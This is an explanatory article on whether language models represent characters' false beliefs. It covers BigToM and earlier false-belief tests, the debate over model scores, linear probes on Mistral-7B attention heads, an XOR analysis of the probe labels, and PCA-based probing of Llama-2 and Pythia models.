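# Probing language model activations for false-belief representations

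## False-belief tests and the inside of a language model

A false-belief task is a short story in which a character misses a change in the world, followed by a question about what the character believes or will do. Psychologists designed it to find out when young children understand that another person can be wrong. In the 2020s, researchers began giving these tasks to large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. Some have also looked inside the models for a record of the character's belief, separate from any record of what is true in the story.

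In one example, a customer wants a cappuccino with oat milk, and Noor, the barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The last sentence has two versions, one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which she does not. The question is then what Noor believes is in the pitcher.

If Noor missed the swap, the right answer is oat milk, although the pitcher holds almond milk. If she saw it, the right answer is almond milk, and her belief matches reality. This second version is the true-belief control. It is needed because a reader who skipped the sentence about the coworker would answer "oat milk" both times, and so would get the false-belief version right without considering what Noor saw. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, whose BigToM dataset contains the Noor story, therefore credit a model with a false-belief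 success only if it also gets the control right (*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, 2023).

Researchers who study a model's activations often replace the question with a statement, because a statement is either true or false. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) follow the story with a statement about what the pitcher contains and give each story-statement pair two labels. The protagonist label records whether the statement is true according to Noor, and the oracle label records whether it is true in the story's world.

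| Noor sees the swap | Statement: the pitcher contains... | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | true | true |
| Yes | oat milk | false | false |
| No | almond milk | false | true |
| No | oat milk | true | false |

When Noor sees the swap, the two labels match, so a true-belief story cannot distinguish a model that tracks Noor's belief from one that tracks only what is in the pitcher. Across all four rows, the labels agree half the time, so knowing what is really in the pitcher doesn't help predict the protagonist label. Anything that predicts that label with well above 50% accuracy on a balanced set has to combine the statement with some clue to whether Noor saw the swap.

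### The test in psychology

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original test in 1983. In its best-known form, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Children between three and nine judged two such sketches. According to the abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place both times, against 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of the cases they got wrong, so poor memory does not explain most of their errors. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the most widely known version, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and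 Anne moves it to a box.

### BigToM

The fame of these stories is a problem for testing language models, because a model trained on large amounts of internet text has probably seen the Sally and Anne story many times. Gandhi and colleagues built BigToM partly to avoid this problem and partly to supply controls that earlier datasets lacked. They started from a causal template, a diagram of what causes what in such a story. In the template, an agent wants something, perceives something, forms a belief and acts on it. Then an event changes the world, and the agent either perceives the event or does not.

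Next they prompted GPT-4 to write one sentence for each slot of the template. The "desire" slot, for example, held Noor's wish to make the drink, and the "causal event" slot held the coworker's swap. They then combined the sentences into stories, including or omitting some depending on what they wanted to test. The 200 filled templates, with 25 conditions each, gave 5,000 items. Some conditions replace the swap with an event that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play. Others state Noor's initial belief explicitly instead of leaving the reader to infer it.

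Three tasks matter most. One is forward belief, the question already described, which requires inferring what the agent believes from what she perceived (P(belief | percept)).

Forward action asks what she will do. A Noor who missed the swap will presumably pour from the pitcher, and a Noor who saw it will go looking for oat milk. The story does not state her belief about the swapped milk, so the reader has to work it out on the way. With the weights that Gandhi and colleagues leave implicit written out:

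P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | desire, belief) × P(belief | percept), summed over the possible beliefs.

Backward belief runs the other way. The story shows the action and leaves out whether the agent noticed the event. Mei, a pearl diver, believes that a certain oyster contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, there is no pearl, and the octopus swims off. Mei dives down to collect the oyster. Nothing in the story settles whether she saw the octopus, but a diver who had seen it would hardly bother, so she probably still believes in the pearl. The inference has to allow for both possibilities about what she perceived:

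P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × Σ P(belief | percept) × P(percept), summed over the possible percepts.

People also find backward belief hard. Gandhi and colleagues' human participants answered correctly for 82% of true-belief stories and 72% of false-belief ones. The next table gives the percentages for GPT-4, which Gandhi and colleagues tested, and for Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model that Zhu and colleagues tested so that they could also examine its internals. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly. Neither model saw a worked example, and the stories did not state the initial belief.

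| Task | GPT-4: true belief | GPT-4: false belief | GPT-4: both | Mistral-7B: true belief | Mistral-7B: false belief | Mistral-7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Forward action | 98 | 81 | 79 | 92 | 30 | 26 |
| Backward belief | 86 | 53 | 40 | 91 | 22 | 16 |

Each question offers two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Mistral-7B scores well below that on forward belief, at 33%, which means it usually picks the real contents of the pitcher whether or not Noor saw the swap. The model might track the milk and ignore Noor, or it might compute Noor's belief somewhere and then fail to use it, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

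GPT-4 wrote the dataset's items, and Gandhi and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on them. To check for circularity, they had Claude 2 write a second set, and GPT-4 scored about as well on it. Roughly 3% of the dataset's items contain common-sense errors. The stories also have similar syntax, which makes it harder to tell whether a result reflects beliefs or sentence patterns.

### Why answers alone did not settle it

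High scores also left room for doubt, and researchers have debated them since early 2023. In an early version of *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, dated March 2023, Kosinski (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. He suggested that theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, may have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

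Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories. One was an "unexpected contents" story, which is related to the Sally-Anne design. A bag is full of popcorn, its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. Asked to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate". It still gave "chocolate" with 95% probability when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 97% when a friend told Sam to ignore the label and she believed the friend. The probability was 87% even when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out, yet GPT-3.5 put 99% probability on Mark thinking that the cat was still in the basket.

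The model did not fail every variation. With the transparent bag, a less direct prompt about what Sam loves eating produced the right answer, popcorn, at 58%. Ullman initially reported a failure there too, then traced the discrepancy to an accidental double space in his prompt. If anything, this sensitivity to a stray space reflects worse on the model than a consistent error would.

Ullman argues by analogy with arithmetic that a few failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then gets 213 × 261 completely wrong, nobody should average the results into a score above 99%, because the one failure suggests that the machine had stored answers and no method. The argument is good, but it assumes that the altered story tests the same ability as the original. Ullman acknowledges that his alterations may expose weak scene understanding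 or relational reasoning as well as weak theory of mind.

Kosinski (2023) responded with a harder test in the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which gave every false-belief story three true-belief controls. In the controls for the popcorn story, the bag was open, the label was correct, or a cousin told Sam what was inside. He also added a reversed version of each story, which here meant swapping popcorn and chocolate. To solve one task, a model now had to answer sixteen prompts correctly. The GPT-3.5 model that had earlier solved 90% of the tasks now solved 20%, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-old children. Kosinski kept his conclusion despite the lower scores. Some of the drop probably comes from the scoring, since one wrong answer in sixteen now fails the whole task.

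Later evidence made the failures harder to interpret. Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4 made fewer errors about transparent containers when they added a line saying that the character can see through the object. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar result from 2025: spelling out what an alteration implies about the world resolves many of the errors on Ullman's modified tasks. A model that can reason from what a character sees to what the character believes could therefore still fail because it did not work out that clear plastic lets the character see inside. A model could also succeed without any grasp of belief, by following a rule such as "when somebody moves a thing and somebody else is absent, name the first location". For a similar reason, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for tests against associative learning in *Do large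 language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski.

Work from 2026 shows a similar pattern. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) summarise the literature as showing that models often match or exceed people on false-belief stories but fail simple modifications of them. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found reliable sensitivity to what a character knows in only 14 of 41 open models. Sohail and colleagues add that identical choices need not come from the same process, and they use economic games to study the processes involved. The alternative is to examine what the model computes as it produces its answer.

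### What there is to look at

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector: a list of numbers, several thousand long in a model of Mistral-7B's size. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds its result to what is already there, so the vector at a given token is a running total of all the contributions so far:

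vector after a layer = vector before the layer + output of the layer

This running total is called the residual stream. "Activations" means the residual stream and all the other numbers the model computes as it processes the text. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same for every story once training ends.

Attention heads are the units within a layer that connect tokens, by copying information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the word "pitcher" in the closing statement, for example, a head might bring in information from the words saying that Noor did not see the swap. Heads cannot copy information from later tokens, and the two versions of the Noor story are identical until the last sentence, so the activations at every token before that sentence are also identical. Any difference between the version where Noor knows about the swap and the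 version where she does not can only appear from that sentence onwards. Zhu and colleagues therefore take the activations of each attention head at the last token, after the model has read both the story and the statement.

A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Researchers calculate how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. In two dimensions, an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Researchers look for directions along which this sum is high for one kind of text and low for another. A few directions together span a subspace, as two crossing lines span a plane.

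A model that represents belief separately from reality might have one direction that gives a high value when a statement is true according to Noor and a low value when it is false according to her, and another that does the same for what is true in the story. The four rows of the label table, plotted along these two directions, would then form four clusters, one near each corner of a rough square. If the model represented only the actual state of the milk, there would be two clusters, and the rows where Noor missed the swap would overlap the rows where she saw it.

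### Whose belief?

The phrase "belief representation" can refer to a belief the model attributes to a character, such as Noor's belief that the pitcher holds oat milk. It can also refer to something the model itself holds true, such as that almonds grow on trees, in whatever sense a model might hold something true. Zhu and colleagues use it for both. When a classifier can recover the oracle label from a model's activations, they take this as evidence that the model represents its own belief alongside the protagonist's.

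The oracle label cannot fully support that reading, because it records only what is true in the story, and the pitcher doesn't exist outside the story. A person can report that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that he existed. A different kind of story could separate what is true in the story from the model's own view. It might be set on a Mars covered in oceans, where one girl is convinced that the planet is dry. For the statement "Mars has oceans", the oracle label would be true and the protagonist label false, but a model asked about the actual planet would presumably answer that it has no oceans. An experimenter could then test whether a direction matches the story's facts or the model's view of the real Mars. BigToM's stories about pitchers and oysters don't allow this test, because the model has no view about those objects apart from the story.

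Studying attribution still requires the oracle label, because Noor's belief has to differ from it. Evidence about what a model itself represents as true would have to come from statements about the actual world. Whether any pattern of activations counts as a belief is a further question, for which philosophers have their own criteria.

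## Training a probe to read a character's belief

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on a set of labelled texts, store the activations and fit the classifier to part of them, without changing the model. If the classifier then correctly predicts the labels of the remaining texts, the activations contain some information that correlates with the label. How much that reveals depends on the label. For example, a probe could probably distinguish stories about milk from stories about oysters almost perfectly, but that would not show whether the model represents beliefs.

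### An early attempt with 76 stories

In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) adapted a method from brain research. Their group had recorded single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex during false-belief tasks, and 49 of the 212 neurons fired at different rates depending on whether the character's belief was true or false. In language models, they treated each number in the activations as the counterpart of a neuron and looked for numbers that also differed between true and false beliefs.

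Jamali and colleagues used 76 short stories, arranged in pairs. In one pair, Ned takes a photo of an apple on a tree. In the false-belief version, he leaves and "is unaware that a wind blows the apple to ground". In the true-belief version, he sees it happen. Both versions end by asking where Ned believes the apple is. The researchers ran the stories through models from four open families (Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2) with up to 40 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a model, and averaged the activations over the question's tokens. Because the question is the same in both versions, any difference between the averages must come from something the model carried forward from the story.

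They first tested the numbers one at a time with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another. In the most responsive layer of Falcon-40B, 6.3% of the numbers differed between true-belief and false-belief stories at the 0.05 significance level. The share expected by chance is probably lower than the usual 5%, because the shared question makes the activations within a pair similar, and a test that ignores the pairing then rarely finds a difference. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, only 0.6% of the numbers differed on average, even in the most responsive layer. Stories with their words in random order make a better baseline, and in the larger models the scrambling significantly reduced the share of responsive numbers.

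Next, the researchers fitted a classifier to all the activations in a layer at once, using three quarters of the pairs, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for 100 random splits and averaged the results over layers. The classifier identified the story type with 67% accuracy in models of up to 7 billion parameters, 75% in models of at least 12 billion and 81% in Falcon-40B, compared with 50% for guessing. With scrambled stories, accuracy fell to 55%.

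Jamali and colleagues conclude that the activations reveal other people's beliefs. But their classifier predicted only whether a story was a true-belief or false-belief story, not what Ned believes. The word "unaware" is enough to identify the type, as is "wasn't looking" in a pair about a jewelry box. In another pair, Charles's wallet falls on the floor in one version and nobody touches it in the other, so the classifier would only need to detect whether anything moved. The scrambled stories rule out an explanation based on word counts alone, but not one based on phrases, because scrambling "Ned is unaware that" destroys the phrase along with the story. The smaller models' results fit the phrase explanation quite well, because these models answered false-belief questions no better than chance, yet the classifier could still identify the story type from their activations two times out of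 three.

### What each label requires

The Noor story shows which label would be harder to predict with such shortcuts. This argument is based on the design of the stories, not on any model's results.

Let s be 1 if Noor sees the coworker swap the milk and 0 if she does not. Let f be 1 if the statement names the final contents of the pitcher, almond milk, and 0 if it names the initial contents, oat milk. With 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", the labels are:

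| s (Noor saw the swap) | f (statement names the final contents) | Oracle label | Protagonist label | s × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Jamali and colleagues predicted the story type, s. A probe for s might detect only the words "does not see" in Noor's story.

The oracle label is f, regardless of what Noor saw. A probe might predict this label fairly well through another shortcut, by detecting bad news in the statement without any information from the story. Many events in BigToM are mishaps, such as a monkey eating the ripe mangoes, a cat crushing the tomatoes, or a cold night wilting the flowers. A reader who saw only the statement "The vase contains wilted flowers" could therefore guess that it describes how things ended up.

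The protagonist label is 1 when s and f match, meaning that either Noor saw the swap and the statement names the final contents, or she did not see it and the statement names the initial contents. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern with the labels reversed, since XOR is true when two inputs differ. Reversing the labels does not change how hard the pattern is for a linear probe. A probe that uses only one cue does no better than chance, because half the statements are true for Noor whatever the value of that cue.

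Having both cues does not help a linear probe either. Such a probe multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and predicts "true" if the total w₁s + w₂f + b is above zero. To get all four rows right, it would need:

- w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 (she saw, final contents)
- b > 0 (she did not see, initial contents)
- w₁ + b < 0 (she saw, initial contents)
- w₂ + b < 0 (she did not see, final contents)

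Adding the two conditions with ">" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the two with "<" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. On a graph of s against f, the four rows are the corners of a square, with the two "true" rows at diagonally opposite corners. No straight line can separate them from the other two rows. A line can get at most three of the four rows right (75%), by cutting off one corner.

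A linear probe can succeed if the activations also contain a number for the combination, such as the product s × f. The total ½ − s − f + 2sf is then +½ in both rows where the statement is true for Noor and −½ in both rows where it is false. So if a linear probe predicts the protagonist label well, the model has combined what Noor saw with what the statement names. This makes the protagonist label a stronger test than the oracle or story-type label, because a model could pass the oracle test without representing anything about Noor and the story-type test without representing anything about the milk.

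### One probe per attention head

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (ICML 2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained probes for both labels. They worked mainly with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of Mistral-7B trained further to follow instructions.

They paired forward-belief stories from BigToM with single statements, leaving out the stories they would use to test the model's answers. They added no question and no instruction to consider anyone's point of view. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so recording every head at the last token gave 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers for each story-statement pair.

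For each head, they fitted one logistic regression to the oracle label and another to the protagonist label. If x is the head's vector, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

ŷ = σ(x·W + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here W is a list of 128 weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. W is also a direction in the head's activation space: the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability. Fitting the probe means choosing the W and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over N story-statement pairs, where y is the correct label, 1 or 0:

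loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

A total of 2, for example, gives a probability of 0.88. That adds 0.13 to the sum if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false, so confident mistakes add the most. If the four rows of the label table are equally common, training on only the two raw cues would not find the line that classifies 75% of statements correctly. The loss is lowest when every weight is zero, which gives each statement a probability of one half.

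Zhu and colleagues also fitted a probe that predicts both labels at once. Two labels have four possible combinations, one for each row of the table, and the probe has its own weights W_k and constant b_k for each:

P(class k) = e^(x·W_k + b_k) / Σ e^(x·W_j + b_j), summed over all four classes j

The loss is the average of −log P for the correct class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

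### What the probes found

Many heads in Mistral predicted the oracle label accurately. They were spread over all but the initial layers, and the best were in the middle. Most heads predicted the protagonist label no better than chance, but Zhu and colleagues found a group of middle-layer heads with validation accuracy above 80%. They then refitted the probes on 100 random splits of the data. The next table gives the best head for each probe, with average accuracies in percent.

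| Probe | Layer and head | All stories | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle label | 14, 31 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 50 |
| Protagonist label | 10, 16 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 50 |
| Both labels at once | 12, 27 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 25 |

The best protagonist head averages 78.3% accuracy across splits, slightly below the 80% in the main text. Both figures can be right, since the width of the reported confidence interval implies that a head's accuracy typically varies by four or five points from one split to another. The average is the safer estimate because the best of a thousand heads on any single split will tend to score above its own average.

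The 78% accuracy is only about three points above the 75% baseline Zhu and colleagues used, but the top heads beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. The baseline is also the highest accuracy a linear classifier could reach using only the two raw cues. Such a classifier would get three of the four rows right, scoring 100% on one type of story and 50% on the other, whereas the best head scores 81% and 76%. These averages could in principle hide splits that favor opposite story types, but the intervals for each type are too narrow for that. Some heads in layer 10 therefore very probably carry noisy information about the combination of the two cues.

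The significance tests deserve some caution. All 100 splits reuse the same stories, so the intervals show how much the result depends on the split but understate the uncertainty about new stories. The ten best protagonist heads are also all in layer 10 and take their input from the same residual stream, so they are closer to one finding than to ten independent ones.

DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the other model they examined, showed the same general pattern. Linear probes could recover both labels, with a bias towards the oracle. These 2024 results come from two models of about 7 billion parameters each, a size the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as relatively small. In later work extending the method, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues report in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* that representations of others' beliefs improve with model size and fine-tuning, and *From Black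 Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies the same head-by-head probes to models that process video.

Mistral often answers false-belief questions wrongly, but its layer 10 heads suggest that it still computes something about the character's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an imbalance inside the model may bias its answers, since many heads represent the oracle label and few represent the protagonist label. This is plausible but incomplete, because DeepSeek has a similar imbalance without Mistral's consistent preference for the wrong option. DeepSeek answers 47% of false-belief questions correctly, which is close to guessing.

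### What the four-class probe adds

The probe that predicts both labels at once looks like the hardest of the three, since guessing gives only 25% accuracy and the best head reaches 79%. Zhu and colleagues take this result as evidence that single heads encode both perspectives together. The label table seems to support only a weaker conclusion, though this is again an inference from the design.

Each of the four classes is one combination of s and f. For example, "True for Noor, false in the story" is the row in which she did not see the swap and the statement names oat milk. A four-class linear probe can identify the correct class from the two raw cues alone. One way is to code each cue as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, then score each class by multiplying each cue by its value in that class and adding the results. The correct class always scores highest, with 2, while the classes that differ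 in one cue score 0 and the class that differs in both scores −2.

A head could therefore reach 100% on the four-class task while encoding "she did not see" and "this names the final contents" as two unrelated facts. The model would not have combined these facts; the researcher would have done so by using a table to convert the predicted class into a protagonist label.

The published accuracies show a small gap that one would expect if a head carried the cues partly separately. A probe on head 27 in layer 12 predicts the joint class correctly 79.0% of the time, so it also gets the protagonist label right at least that often. But the same head is not among the ten best when probes are trained on the protagonist label alone, so its accuracy in that case is at most 76.5%.

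Similar reasoning applies to a further test in which Zhu and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 256 units. Accuracy went up overall, and they infer that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex form. However, a network with a hidden layer can compute an exclusive-or, so if it receives s and f separately, it will learn to predict the protagonist label even if the model never combines them. A linear probe's simplicity is an advantage for this label because the probe cannot compute the combination it is supposed to detect.

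### Stories without "does not see"

All the forward-belief stories state whether the character noticed the event, so a head could get s from a stock phrase. Zhu and colleagues also probed backward-belief stories, which omit that statement and give the character's next action instead. Heads that did well on forward belief tended to do well on backward belief too, and the probes found very similar directions for both. This suggests that the directions don't depend on particular words such as "does not see".

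They also probed the models on ToMi, an older dataset with a different style of story. In one example, Evelyn and Owen are in a cellar where a belt lies in a bathtub. Evelyn leaves, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope. The story is paired with an action, "Look for the belt in the bathtub", instead of a statement about the belt, and the text doesn't mention what Evelyn noticed. Probes on most heads in DeepSeek could still predict the oracle label, and probes on a few heads in the middle layers could also predict the protagonist label. In Mistral, a head's accuracy on BigToM correlated at 0.86 with its accuracy on ToMi, though the probe directions for the two datasets were only moderately similar.

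The correlation is less informative than it looks, because it comes from the four-class probes, which need only the separate cues. Heads in the earliest layers also do badly on nearly everything, which alone would produce a sizeable correlation. The protagonist results on ToMi are better evidence, because a probe there must have used the order of events, or at least the sentence in which Evelyn leaves, to detect her absence.

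Zhu and colleagues also traced which words in the BigToM stories the four-class directions depend on. They calculated how much a small change to each token's vector would move a head's activation along the direction for "true for the character, false in the story". The strongest effects came from the words describing the character's desire and first action, the event that changes the situation, and whether she noticed it. A head would depend on these words whether it represented her belief or merely carried the two cues side by side, so this result does not distinguish the two possibilities.

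### Could the pattern arise by accident?

Even if the activations contain the combination of s and f, the model may not have computed it for any purpose. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, posted in January 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, discusses this problem. It describes experiments in which linear probes recovered exclusive-ors that no model should need, such as the exclusive-or of whether a statement is true and whether the text contains the word "banana".

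One participant proposed interference as an explanation. If some attention heads carry information about both features, the two compete for the heads' limited attention, and the model records one feature slightly differently when the other is present. In the Noor story, this could add a small term to the activations, such as 0.1 × s × f, only when she saw the swap and the statement names the final contents. A probe that gives this term a weight of 20 turns it into 2sf, and can then compute the same ½ − s − f + 2sf that classified all four rows correctly. The probe would be amplifying a side effect of interference, but the result would look like a representation of belief.

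The same participant pointed out that such accidental patterns should be faint, with little distance between the two classes. Mistral's protagonist probes, which scored 78% against 98% for the oracle, could be picking up patterns of this kind. The scores would equally fit a model that does track beliefs but does so badly, and Mistral's answers suggest that it tracks them badly.

The protagonist label should also be taken more seriously than the banana example because, as another participant argued, representing what is true according to a character called Alice is useful to a language model, whereas representing truth combined with bananas is not. Fiction, news and ordinary conversation are full of people who are wrong about something, and keeping track of their mistaken beliefs helps a model predict what they say next. This makes it more likely in advance that a model represents a character's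 beliefs for that purpose, but it is not evidence that Mistral does.

To help separate the two explanations, researchers could train the same probes on the same stories to predict a useless combination, such as whether the statement names the final contents combined with whether the main character is a woman. If the layer 10 probe also reached 78%, the result for Noor's belief would mean very little. If it stayed near 50%, interference would be a poor explanation. Even then, the belief probe would show only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

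## Finding the few dimensions that carry belief with PCA

The information that a belief probe detects may take up only a small part of the activation space. Zhu and colleagues looked for this information in single attention heads, whose vectors hold 128 numbers. The residual stream is much wider, with 4,096 numbers per token in Llama-2-7B and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B, two open models from Meta. A probe on vectors that wide has thousands of weights, so it can overfit to quirks of the training stories.

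Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to shrink activation vectors before training a probe. It finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the labels, and discards the rest. If a probe still works on the reduced vectors, the directions PCA kept contain the information it needs.

### From covariance to a smaller probe

Suppose a researcher has stored one activation vector aᵢ, d numbers long, for each of N story-statement pairs. PCA starts by computing the average vector and subtracting it from every activation, which centres the cloud of points on zero. The covariance matrix C then records how the numbers vary together:

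μ = (1/N) Σ aᵢ

C = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μ)(aᵢ − μ)ᵀ

C is a table with d rows and d columns. The entry in row 3, column 7 is positive if the third and seventh numbers tend to be high in the same stories, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The diagonal holds the variance of each number.

For any direction v of length 1, the variance of the activations along it is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible, and it always satisfies

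Cv = λv

A vector with this property is an eigenvector of C: multiplying it by C stretches or shrinks it but leaves it on the same line. Its eigenvalue λ is the variance along that line. Each later component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

If each activation has only two numbers, each with variance 2, and their covariance is 1, the covariance matrix C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the variances along these two directions are 3 and 1. The first component is therefore the direction (1, 1), in which both numbers increase together, and it accounts for 3 of the 4 units of variance.

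To reduce the activations to k numbers, the researcher puts the first k components side by side as the columns of a matrix V and computes k coordinates for each activation. The probe then trains on those coordinates:

z = Vᵀ(a − μ)

ŷ = σ(w·z + b)

This probe has k weights instead of d. It is still a linear probe on the original activations, because w·z equals (Vw)·(a − μ), but its direction, Vw, has to be a linear combination of the first k components.

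### Twelve models, four values of k

Bortoletto and colleagues applied this method to six Llama-2 models and six from Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They used the same kind of story-statement pairs as Zhu and colleagues, but took activations from the residual stream at the last token instead of from single attention heads. For each layer and each label (protagonist and oracle), they trained one probe on the full activations and others on the first 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 principal components. They skipped the 1,000-component probes for the smallest Pythia model, whose activation vectors have only 512 dimensions.

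They had reason to worry about memorising, because in early layers the full probes predicted the protagonist label worse than random guessing, which they attribute to overfitting. They report up to 16,385 learnable parameters for Llama-2-70B. A logistic regression with one weight per dimension, as they define their probe, would have 8,193, but that is still a lot to fit on a few hundred stories.

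They found that a smaller number of components generally recovers most of the original accuracy. They plot a curve for each k across the layers of each model, but don't give an accuracy for any particular k in the text or tables. On the full activations, protagonist probes reached around 80% accuracy for Llama-2-13B and around 60% for Pythia-12B. Oracle probes came close to 100%, and reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia model.

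"Most of the original accuracy" is a weak criterion for a label with two values. Guessing scores 50%, which is already 63% of Llama-2-13B's accuracy and 83% of Pythia-12B's. A better measure counts only the part above guessing:

share recovered = (accuracy with k components − 50) / (accuracy with all − 50)

If a two-component probe on Llama-2-13B scored 65%, for example, it would keep 81% of the full probe's accuracy but only half of its gain over chance. Pythia-12B's full probe beats chance by only about ten points, so its curves are weak evidence about which dimensions carry belief.

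Whether k is small also depends on the width of the model. The table gives k as a percentage of the number of dimensions.

| Model | Width | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 19.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 97.7 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 48.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 24.4 |
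| Pythia-12B, Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8,192 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12.2 |

A thousand components is nearly the full width of Pythia-410M's activations and an eighth of Llama-2-70B's. But the number of training examples matters more than the width. After centring, N points span at most N − 1 dimensions, just as two points span a line and three span a plane. BigToM has 200 templates, so using two versions of each forward-belief story and two statements per version would give 800 story-statement pairs. PCA could find at most 799 components in them, so keeping 1,000 would discard nothing.

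Bortoletto and colleagues do not say how many pairs they trained on. They may have had more than 800, for instance if they included the stories that state the character's initial belief. Even so, 1,000 components would probably keep nearly all the variation in a dataset built from 200 templates, so a probe that works on them provides almost no evidence that a few dimensions carry belief.

### Does belief lie in a low-dimensional subspace?

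Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that belief representations are "embedded in a low-dimensional subspace" spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, but they do not specify k. They draw this conclusion directly after a control test with shuffled labels, in which probes stayed at chance. For the reduced activations, they ran that control only at 100 and 1,000 components, so their argument rests on a hundred dimensions or more. Strong accuracy at k = 2 would support a much more striking claim, which they do not make.

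Counting dimensions this way has a deeper problem, because a linear probe for a yes-or-no label uses exactly one direction, its weight vector, however wide the activations are. Once the full probe succeeded, Bortoletto and colleagues therefore knew that one dimension could predict the label just as well. PCA adds information about whether that direction lies among the high-variance directions or outside them.

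Suppose that belief occupies a single direction, which ranks thirtieth by variance. Probes on the top 2 or 10 components would fail and a probe on the top 100 would succeed, because 29 other directions vary more. These results would not show that belief takes between 10 and 100 dimensions.

In BigToM, many things vary besides belief. The average activations for its 200 topics can spread over as many as 199 dimensions, and belief will appear among the top principal components only if it accounts for enough variance relative to these topic differences. If k = 100 recovers nearly all of the above-chance accuracy, then the difference between what is true and false for the protagonist is fairly large compared with the minor differences between topics. That would be some evidence against the idea that the protagonist label is only a faint side effect of interference between two cues.

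Two further comparisons would make the conclusion firmer, but Bortoletto and colleagues report neither. The first is to train a probe on activations projected onto k random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 random directions keep on average about a quarter of the squared distance between any two groups, so a probe would probably recover some accuracy there too. The top k components are special only if a probe does better on them than on the random directions. The second is to delete the top k components and train a probe on what is left. If that probe still worked, the information about belief would not be confined to those components.

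Probes trained on true-or-false labels also cannot show how many directions a model needs to represent the content of her belief (oat milk, as opposed to almond milk, water or an empty pitcher). It would presumably need more than it does for a true-or-false distinction.

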